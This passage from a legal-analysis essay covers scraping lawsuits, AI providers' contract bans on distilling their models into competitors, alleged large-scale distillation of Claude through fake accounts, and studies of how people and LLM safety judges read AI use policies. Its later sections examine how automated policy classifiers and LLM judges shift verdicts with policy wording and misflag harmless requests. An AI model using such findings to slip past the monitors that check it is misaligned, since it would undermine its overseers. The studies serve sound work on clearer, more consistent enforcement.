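Chen held that even if the terms had covered logged-out scraping, this survival clause would not have applied to scraping that began after the accounts closed. Courts avoid reading a contract as creating a permanent duty unless its wording clearly requires one. The clause preserved the whole section, including rules about who may open an account, which make no sense for someone who no longer has one. Meta's reading would also have barred anyone who opened an account for a minute from logged-out scraping for life, while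 everyone else remained free to do it.

Meta objected that the clause would then do nothing. Chen answered that the clause still let Meta sue over earlier breaches in the court the terms specified. Bright Data also conceded that the clause would cover selling data after closure if Bright Data had wrongly collected it before. Meta's position on Instagram was even weaker, because Instagram's terms had no survival clause and stated that Facebook's terms did not apply.

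The only remaining claim was that Bright Data had interfered with other people's contracts. Walker writes in *Bright Data v Meta 2026* that Meta dropped it and gave up its right to appeal. Terms can still bind scrapers, however. Chen had earlier ruled for LinkedIn on its contract claims against another scraper, hiQ Labs, according to *Game On! Bright Data Scores Major Victory in Web-Scraping Dispute with Meta* (2024), a guest post on Eric Goldman's blog.

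### Wording that might have changed the result

Restoring the 2009 words would have removed much of Bright Data's argument about "use". It would not have helped against somebody who never opened an account, because Facebook showed its terms only to people who were signing up. Bright Data had agreed to the terms, however, so Meta might have won with this clause:

"While you have an account, and for one year after it closes, you shall not collect data from Facebook or Instagram by automated means, whether or not you are logged in."

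This ban depends on having an account rather than on "use", and it has an end date, but two risks remain. Chen noted that a restraint on trade must relate to a valid contract and be no wider than the company's legitimate interest requires, and Bright Data's advertising accounts had nothing to do with its scraping. Copyright law could also displace Meta's claim, as it did X's original claims, and a better definition of "use" would not prevent that.

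Meta could have protected the pages more reliably by requiring everyone to log in, since every reader would then have accepted the terms. But casual visitors and search engines would have lost access.

### Reddit's contract claim against Anthropic

In June 2025 Reddit sued Anthropic in a California state court, alleging that Anthropic had scraped users' posts to train Claude. One of the five claims is breach of Reddit's user agreement. Anthropic moved the case to federal court, arguing that Reddit's complaint was really about copying. Whether the claims are treated as copyright or contract claims matters because fair use is a defence to copyright infringement but not to breach of contract. Vivek Jayaram, an intellectual property lawyer, said in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Tries to Keep Reddit Scraping Row in Federal Court* that Reddit wanted to avoid copyright claims because they are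 harder to prove.

Judge Thompson sent the case back to state court in March 2026. Crowell & Moring's *Northern District of California Court Holds State Tort and Contract Claims* (2026) explains that she considered the agreement's limit on commercial scraping different in kind from the duties copyright imposes.

*Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court* (Rijo, 2026) points out that Thompson's order decides only where the case is heard and relies on Reddit's allegations, even though it says "the Court finds that Anthropic and Reddit are contractually bound by Reddit's User Agreement". Anthropic's lawyer called the supposed contract "an allegation of a bargain". When Rijo wrote in late September, Anthropic had not yet had to answer the claims on their merits.

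The state court will therefore have to decide whether Anthropic ever agreed to the terms. If its bots only visited public pages, Anthropic can argue, as Bright Data did, that a visitor is not bound. Reddit may find it easier to show what the terms mean. According to Rijo, Anthropic's lawyer agreed at a hearing that the user agreement allows bots onto the site but prohibits scraping. The difference between the two still needs explaining, because a search engine's bot also copies the pages it visits. Commercial purpose would not separate them, since a search engine that sells advertising also has a commercial purpose.

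A court allowed Reddit to proceed with a separate suit against the AI search company Perplexity and the scraping firm SerpApi, according to MediaPost's *Reddit Can Proceed With Scraping Claims Against Perplexity, SerpApi* (2026). Reddit alleges that the companies took its posts from Google's search results. A ban on scraping Reddit's own site would be a poor basis for that claim, because the companies could answer that they never visited the site.

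### How providers forbid training competing models

Training a model on another model's outputs is called distillation. A developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions, but their terms forbid customers from using it to build competing models.

OpenAI's consumer wording appears in its *Europe Terms of Use*, and its business agreement has a longer version with an exception. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* have been in effect since June 2025, according to *Anthropic Commercial Terms*, a page from the terms-tracking service ConductAtlas. Google's terms for developers using its Gemini models contain a similar ban.

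| Terms | What the customer may not do |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, consumers | Use output "to develop models that compete with OpenAI" |
| OpenAI, businesses | Use output to develop AI models that compete with OpenAI's "products and services", "except for a Permitted Exception" |
| Anthropic, businesses | "access the Services to build a competing product or service", including to train competing models |
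| Google, developers | Use the service to develop models that compete with it |

Anthropic's ban is the broadest in one respect, because it covers any competing product, not just models. A company that asks Claude to write code for a rival chatbot's payment page may be building a competing product, even if it trains nothing on Claude's answers. OpenAI's ban would not cover using its models to write that code.

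OpenAI's ban is also broader because it covers using output to develop a competing model, while Anthropic's covers accessing the service to do so. Suppose a shop uses a chatbot to answer customers for a year, keeps the transcripts, and then decides to train a rival chatbot on them. That falls under OpenAI's wording, whatever the shop originally intended. But the shop can argue that Anthropic's wording doesn't apply, because it accessed the service to answer customers and only later decided to train a rival. Anthropic could close this gap by adding "or use outputs" after "access the Services".

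The difference could also matter if a customer argued that copyright law displaces the ban. Thompson's reasons for sending back Reddit's case against Anthropic emphasised limits on how and why somebody accesses a service. Anthropic's clause is such a limit, whereas OpenAI's restricts what people do with text they already have, which is closer to copyright. The ruling, which Anthropic lost, may therefore help it defend its own clause.

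### What competes, and with what

None of the clauses quoted above defines how similar two products must be before they compete. General-purpose models can write, translate, program and summarise, so a provider could claim to compete with almost any software that handles text. A customer would reply that products compete only if buyers treat them as substitutes. Because these are the provider's standard terms, a court that still found "compete" unclear might favour the customer's reading.

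Whether a product competes with the provider's can also change after the customer has built it. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both launched healthcare products in January 2026. Suppose a small firm had used their models' outputs in 2025 to train a system that explains medical records to patients. The firm could argue that it developed the system before either company had a competing product. That argument would be weaker if the firm used new outputs to update the system in February 2026. Fixing the date of comparison in the contract would solve this, for example with the wording "products that Provider offered on the date of the output".

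A bank that trains a model as an internal tool for its employees doesn't sell the model, so it doesn't compete with the provider in the ordinary sense. But the bank may stop paying the provider, which then loses the same revenue as if a rival had won the customer.

The exception in OpenAI's *Business terms* (2023) allowed customers to use output to develop models that mainly classify or organise data, as long as they did not distribute or sell them, and to fine-tune OpenAI's own models. OpenAI would not have needed to permit undistributed classifiers if internal tools never competed. A court that tries to give every term some effect could therefore infer that the ban covers other internal models, such as the bank's chatbot, so the exception may have widened the ban. The bank's best reply is that companies also write exceptions just to reassure customers.

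People who find outputs online have usually promised the provider nothing. A developer who downloads a public collection of ChatGPT conversations is in much the same position as a logged-out visitor to Facebook. This is less clear if the developer also has an OpenAI account, as Bright Data had accounts with Meta. OpenAI could argue that the developer has promised not to use "Output" in this way, and the developer would answer that "Output" means only the answers to its own prompts. Anthropic's clause is easier to avoid, because reading a public file isn't accessing Anthropic's service.

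### Three users

Suppose a retailer asks a model to label 40,000 customer emails as refunds, complaints or delivery questions, then uses the labels to train a small program that sorts new emails. If OpenAI's current "Permitted Exception" matches the 2023 text, it expressly allows this until the retailer sells the program to other shops. If the retailer did sell it, OpenAI would still have to show that an email sorter competes with its products. Anthropic's and Google's bans probably don't cover the retailer either, but it would have to rely on the meaning of "competing" rather than on an express permission.

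The retailer could unknowingly break a different rule. Davidson and colleagues quote an Anthropic ban on systems that "infer emotions of a natural person, except for medical or safety reasons". That ban may apply if the retailer adds a label for angry customers, even though the program doesn't compete with anyone.

Suppose university researchers train a small open chatbot on 100,000 model outputs and release it for free. A free product can still take customers from a paid one. Under OpenAI's wording, the restriction depends on whether the model competes, so a research purpose is no defence. A model too weak to replace ChatGPT arguably doesn't compete, but that argument would weaken as the model improved. Under Anthropic's wording, the researchers could add that they accessed Claude to study training methods, not to build a product. This argument would be stronger if they published only their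 results instead of a ready-made chatbot.

Companies that download a university's model have not agreed to OpenAI's or Anthropic's terms. A provider that wants to stop them from using the model has to stop the university from releasing it, which gives the provider a reason to interpret "compete" broadly when applying its terms to universities.

**A rival laboratory trains on outputs at scale.** A company that sells a general-purpose chatbot and collects millions of answers from another provider's model to improve it breaches all four versions in the table if it agreed to them. There is little doubt about the wording, so the dispute would be about who opened the accounts and what happened to the answers. The company might close its accounts before it starts training. Meta's survival clause shows why a provider should state that the ban still covers outputs obtained while the account was open.

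### The accusations of 2025 and 2026

In January 2025 OpenAI said it had seen evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had distilled its models. Anthropic made much more detailed accusations in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, in breach of Anthropic's terms and its restrictions on where people may use Claude.

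In June Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude between April and June, according to Constantin's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (2026). By September it was accusing seven China-based laboratories of distilling Claude. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges to one Alibaba operation, which targeted the reasoning of two Claude models.

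Alibaba had not responded to questions from the Chinese newspaper Global Times about the June accusation. The newspaper's article, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), quotes Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and noted that distillation is common across the industry. Anthropic agrees that the technique is widely used and legitimate. That leaves open whether the laboratories did what Anthropic describes and, separately, whether Anthropic is entitled to forbid it.

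Anthropic says it disrupted the campaigns, and it has publicised them and taken its complaint to Congress. As of early December 2026, no court is publicly known to have ruled on a ban on training competing models. In a lawsuit, Anthropic would have to connect each fake account to a laboratory and put a figure on its loss. If it won, it might still have to enforce the judgment in China.

Some of the alleged methods also fit the contract poorly. According to ClawBeat, the laboratories sometimes bought users' transcripts from resellers. A laboratory that only bought transcripts may never have accepted Anthropic's terms or accessed its service. The contract covers the resellers more clearly if they had accounts, because the full clause, which ConductAtlas reproduces, also forbids customers to "support any third party's attempt" to build a competing product. The laboratories allegedly also rerouted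 their own customers' requests to Claude without telling those customers. Anthropic could treat that as unauthorised resale, which the same clause bans, without having to prove that anyone trained a model.

### Competition, research and the providers' reply

Critics object that a company which learned from other people's writing should not stop others from learning from its model. Anthropic faces this objection because it is defending itself against Reddit while accusing other companies of breaking its terms. The two positions do not strictly contradict each other, since Anthropic denies that it made a contract with Reddit, whereas its customers have to accept its terms. But the fairness objection still has force, and a lab that Anthropic sued could reuse Anthropic's argument against Reddit that such contract claims are really about copying.

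A ban on competing models also affects people who copy nothing of value. A start-up may avoid labelling its data with the best available model because it cannot tell whether it will later count as a competitor. Davidson and colleagues, who compared the terms of five providers in November 2025, warn that AI companies may struggle to stay within the terms even when benchmarking their own models against a provider's. They also found that researchers have to guess what vague restrictions cover and keep checking whether the terms have changed. They propose a standard "Research Use" addendum, modelled on academic software licences, that would permit genuine research with ethical oversight. The addendum would settle the university's case only if it specified whether researchers may publish the models they train.

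The providers' commercial reply is that they paid to develop the model and should not have to help a competitor copy it cheaply. Distillation can reproduce some of a model's abilities at a fraction of the original cost, so a provider that couldn't prevent it might charge more or restrict access. This argument supports a ban on training general-purpose rivals on large numbers of outputs. It is a much weaker justification for Anthropic's ban on building any competing product, because the customer in the payment-page example pays the normal price for ordinary programming help.

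Anthropic also makes a safety argument. It warns that distilled models are unlikely to keep the safeguards that stop people from using Claude to develop biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and that foreign laboratories could pass those abilities to armies and intelligence agencies. The danger may be real, but the clause is a poor match for it. It forbids a careful competitor to train a model with better safeguards than Claude's, and it permits a customer to train a model without any safeguards as long as the model doesn't compete. A provider whose main concern was safety could write:

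"Customer shall not publish or sell a model trained on outputs unless the model refuses requests for help with biological weapons and cyberattacks at least as reliably as Provider's model did when it produced the outputs."

The provider could test a published model against this clause without knowing why the customer trained it. The customer would need access to the older model to check its own compliance, and anyone who downloaded the new model could still remove its refusals. The clause would let a rival laboratory copy Claude's other abilities, so a provider that wants to prevent that still needs a ban on training competing models.

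## How differently readers understand the same AI rule

Few disputes over AI use restrictions reach a judge. Usually a customer or employee reads the rule and decides what to do, and the provider's software may then check the result. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 measured how closely such readers agree with the rule's author or with each other.

### Freelancers and their clients' AI policies

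Hwang, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission*, studied freelance work because clients there write their own AI rules. They interviewed 41 freelancers from five platforms, including Upwork and Fiverr, then surveyed 100. Next, they asked 145 clients to copy out their AI policy, or write one if they had none, and choose which of five levels of AI use they meant to permit. Finally, 100 new freelancers each read five of these policies, one from each level, and chose the level they thought the client meant.

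| What the client meant | Average error, in levels | Error relative to the spread of answers (Cohen's d) | Average error from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI use | +0.3 | 0.38 | +2 |
| AI for minor tasks | +0.8 | 0.74 | +1 |
| AI for major tasks | −0.1 | −0.13 | 0 |
| AI as much as possible | −0.5 | −0.48 | −1 |
| Full automation | −1.4 | −1.36 | −2 |

A plus sign means workers thought the policy permitted more than the client intended. The errors in levels follow from the study's regression, and the last column is based on a hypothetical reader who picks each level equally often.

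The scale itself explains part of this pattern, because a total ban can only be misread as more permissive and full automation only as more restrictive. Workers read total bans far more accurately than someone guessing would, but their average error on policies for minor tasks was close to a guesser's. The average error for major tasks is near zero mainly because answers varied widely and errors in both directions cancelled out. The largest error, for full automation, is probably based on seven policies or fewer, because under 5% of clients wanted that much AI.

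### Why partial permission was hard to read

Workers also rated specific uses, such as editing text, under each policy. Their ratings differed most from the clients' intentions when the policy permitted AI only for minor or only for major tasks, because the two groups disagreed about which tasks were minor and which were major. Workers considered drafting emails minor, while clients considered it major if a customer would read the email. Clients always considered generating ideas major, but many workers thought early brainstorming was minor. Workers judged data analysis by whether the data was sensitive, and clients judged it by whether analysis was the job they were paying for. Both groups agreed that proofreading was minor.

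The policies seldom settled these questions. Clients told workers to use AI "with common sense" or to avoid it on "sensitive topics" without defining either phrase. Several clients barred AI from "making final decisions" but didn't say which decisions they meant or address earlier steps, such as research, that also shape the result.

Some policies that clients classed as "no AI use" still allowed AI for drafting or administrative work. Hwang and colleagues treated the client's chosen level as the right answer, so a worker who noticed this and chose "minor tasks" was marked wrong. A court would start from the words and might well side with the worker. The study therefore measures clients' poor wording as well as workers' misreading, and it doesn't show how a judge with access to the parties' emails would decide.

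Hwang and colleagues recommend parallel lists of permitted and prohibited uses, although they did not test whether lists reduce errors. A client could write: "Worker may use AI to proofread and to search public information. Worker shall not use AI to draft anything that Client's customers will read. Worker shall ask before any other use." The last sentence covers uses the client may not have thought of, such as data analysis and brainstorming.

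### What workers planned to do

Workers' plans for using AI did not differ significantly from what they thought each policy permitted. If they behave as they answered, most breaches would come from misreading the policy rather than defying it, and clearer wording would prevent many of them. But workers answered the questions about their plans and about what was permitted one after the other, which encourages consistent answers, and nobody observed them at work.

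In the interviews, freelancers were less cautious about jobs that came without an AI policy. One interpreted an order for 500 spreadsheet tasks due the following Wednesday as "a clear green light for AI". Another, in a remark that gave the paper its title, reasoned that the benefits of using AI far outweighed the risk of an angry client.

Clients can't count on workers to report a misreading. About 26% of clients expected workers to disclose AI use without being asked, but only 9% of workers said they would. Under a total ban, clients expected workers to admit a violation, but workers often saw the ban as a reason to keep quiet. Clients were only moderately confident they could recognise AI-assisted work, rating their ability at 3.11 out of 5.

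### Two comparisons of providers' terms

Customers of the large AI providers face much longer documents. Davidson and colleagues compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI. They listed Anthropic's clauses first because those were the most extensive, then looked for matches in the other companies' terms and added anything new. Anthropic's terms covered all 15 of the resulting categories, OpenAI's covered 13, Google's 10, DeepSeek's 8 and xAI's 7.

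These counts depend partly on the method, since the categories came from Anthropic's and OpenAI's own headings. They also don't measure how detailed each policy is. Google's ten categories often contain only a few broad clauses, while OpenAI's section on minors names grooming, dangerous challenges and shaming children about their bodies.

In *Terms of (Ab)Use*, Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) examined six services from the position of a consumer in the European Union: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini and Le Chat, from the French company Mistral. They included a linked document only if the terms made it part of the contract, which left 21 documents. Two annotators then separately answered 59 questions about each service.

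The annotators' answers differed in 86 cases. If each case concerned one question, they disagreed on about a quarter of the 354 answers, despite instructions to record only factual statements and avoid interpretation. In about two-thirds of the cases, one annotator reported information that the other did not. They disagreed 24 times on Copilot's five documents and twice on Le Chat's single document, but only eight times on ChatGPT's seven, so splitting terms across documents doesn't fully explain the disagreements. The pairs settled every discrepancy with the help of a colleague who had experience with legal terms, but an ordinary customer can't arrange such help.

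All six services listed prohibited inputs and outputs, but none defined permitted uses. Every provider except Google also qualified some terms by referring to applicable law without saying which law that was. A customer who reads that a restriction applies "to the extent permitted by law" must research the law to find out whether it applies.

Coding a contract's terms can also remove the words that determine what it permits. Pandit and colleagues recorded that ChatGPT's terms do not let users train models on its outputs, but OpenAI's consumer terms forbid this only for models that compete with OpenAI. The codebook had no separate answer for a partial ban.

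### Restrictions that researchers did not expect

Davidson and colleagues found several clauses that could restrict ordinary research. For example, OpenAI must review and approve use for "national security or intelligence purposes", but they found no direct link for requesting approval. A university team with military funding may not know whether its project needs approval or whom to ask.

OpenAI also forbids predicting whether someone will commit a crime "based solely on their personal traits or on profiling". Davidson and colleagues worry that this rule would prevent research on online warning signs of terrorism. The word "solely" may permit a study that also considers what people wrote about their plans, though this reading depends on that one word.

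Anthropic's ban on inferring emotions applies in every setting, while OpenAI's covers only workplaces and education. A sociologist who measures anger in social media posts could therefore break Anthropic's rule but not OpenAI's, although OpenAI separately bans classifying individuals by their social behaviour. Psychologists who deceive volunteers in experiments might also break Anthropic's ban on "subliminal, manipulative, or deceptive techniques". Their best argument is that the ban covers developing a product or supporting a service, and an experiment may do neither.

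Pandit and colleagues singled out a clause in Mistral's terms that forbids customers from reporting a "serious incident" to an authority unless AI law requires it. European law requires companies that provide or deploy AI to report such incidents, but Mistral's terms didn't distinguish these companies from individual consumers.

Neither comparison shows how customers behave or how often providers enforce their terms. When users of xAI's chatbot Grok generated sexualised images of children around the start of 2026, xAI's terms already prohibited compromising child safety. Davidson and colleagues found no specific ban in those terms on similar images of adults.

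### Five models and one rule

Providers increasingly use models to check compliance with their rules, so it matters whether different models apply a rule in the same way. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which five openly available models judged whether the same chatbot response complied with the same rule. The researchers adapted 56 rules from the principles that Anthropic published for Claude in 2023 and took the responses from WildChat, a collection of real conversations.

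For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For two rules, this happened in more than 85% of conversations. One required a response to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", and the other required it to recognise a right to equality.

A conversation counts as a disagreement if even one of the five models gives a different answer, so these figures look worse than a comparison of two models would. If each model independently departed from the usual answer 13% of the time, the five would fail to agree in half the conversations, but any given pair would disagree in only 23%.

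The models also had to answer yes or no even when a rule was irrelevant. A soup recipe does not "clearly recognize a right to universal equality", so a literal reader would answer no. Another reader would answer yes because the recipe doesn't threaten anyone's equality. Acceptable-use policies should cause this problem less often because they are mostly bans, and a soup recipe clearly breaks none of them.

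### Clearer rules and shared instructions

He and colleagues then had a language model rewrite five rules to reduce disagreement. To test the new versions, they prompted a single model to apply each rule in 12 ways based on American legal interpretation, such as reading the text narrowly or following its broad purpose. They scored disagreement from 0, when all 12 answers matched, to 1, when they split evenly.

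One rule said that a response must "discourage and oppose" torture and other cruelty. After it was changed to say that a response must not "promote or condone" them, average disagreement over 5,000 conversations fell from 0.265 to 0.027. Disagreement on the other four rules fell from between 0.317 and 0.413 to below 0.1.

For three of the five rules, the rewriting turned a duty into a ban, which probably explains much of the improvement. It also changed the meaning. For example, a neutral history of torture may fail the original rule because it doesn't oppose torture, but it passes the new one. Most of the seven human reviewers still saw no substantial change in the selected revisions.

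A simpler rewriting method did much worse with the reviewers. It turned a rule about minimising long-term risks to humanity into a demand for "at least one original, sustainable, and safety-promoting song or rhyme". Readers may well agree on whether a response contains a song, but that has little to do with the rule's purpose.

The second approach left the rules unchanged and told all five models how to interpret them. On the five rules that had divided the models most, disagreement was at or near its highest when the models received no such instruction. The best instruction depended on the rule. Most of the 12 instructions reduced disagreement about a rule against unsupported assumptions about the user, but only one reduced it overall for the rule about humanity's benefit, and the other 11 increased it.

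Contracts can also include such instructions. Llama's ban on military uses leaves it unclear whether an army dentist may use the model to schedule appointments. Meta could settle this by adding, "Each listed example is forbidden even if the particular use is harmless."

*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) objects to treating disagreement as an error to remove. People reasonably disagree about what benefits humanity, and if every model gave the same answer, users might not notice that somebody had made a contested choice. The objection is strongest for broad moral rules. Contracts have a better standard of correctness, which is what the parties agreed. But five models that agree on the ordinary meaning of "surveillance" can still be wrong if the parties' emails show they used the word differently.

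### When a classifier enforces the policy

All six services that Pandit and colleagues examined mention automated filtering in their terms, but none explains how it works. A violation can lead to suspension or termination, but the terms don't specify which violations lead to which penalty. Four of the six offer some human involvement in those decisions.

How the classifier applies the policy then determines what customers can do in practice. Suppose a policy bans "tracking a person without consent", and a delivery company asks a chatbot to summarise its drivers' location logs. The drivers have consented in writing, so the contract permits the request, but the classifier blocks it because it receives only names and places, with no record of their consent. The company would struggle to claim compensation, because providers' terms generally disclaim any promise about how well the service works.

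The opposite error is answering a request for a forbidden use. A stalker who describes the victim's car as "my delivery van" may get an answer but is still breaking the contract. The provider's silence doesn't count as acceptance, because the provider didn't know about the use.

In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) tested how a policy's wording affects automated verdicts. LLMs read records of AI agents' actions and labelled each record safe or unsafe. Switching from strict wording, such as "any violation", to lenient wording, such as "clear and significant violations", changed 32% to 71% of the verdicts, almost always towards "safe". A drafter would want the models to respond to that difference.

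But three of the four small models also changed some verdicts after edits that human annotators agreed had kept the policy's meaning. Moving exceptions to the front of the policy changed 6% to 9% of these models' verdicts, beyond the variation between identical runs. A larger model, GPT-5.6-sol, showed no such effect, although its verdicts differed in 6.3% of comparisons between identical runs. Weng and colleagues did not test providers' own classifiers, which may be more or less consistent than these models.

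Providers can use this inconsistency as a warning. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a system that checks each case against several paraphrases of a policy and refers it to the policy's writers if the verdicts differ. Providers can also look for problems before they publish a change. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) measures ambiguity by how much readers disagree over concrete cases. A model writes these cases so that they comply with one version of a policy but violate another. A provider planning to replace "tracking" with "surveillance" could use such cases to see which customers the change would affect.

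Even an accurate classifier can be a poor basis for suspending customers. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 of a million daily requests break the policy. A classifier that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag 950 violations and 9,990 harmless requests. Only about 9% of the flags would be correct. A customer could therefore ask for this clause:

"Provider may block any request that its software flags. Provider may suspend Customer only if an employee who has read the request and any explanation from Customer reasonably believes that the request breaks this policy."

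The software can still stop a dangerous request immediately, but the delivery company can show a person the drivers' consent before it loses its account. A provider that has promised not to read its customers' data, as Microsoft did, would need an exception for flagged requests.
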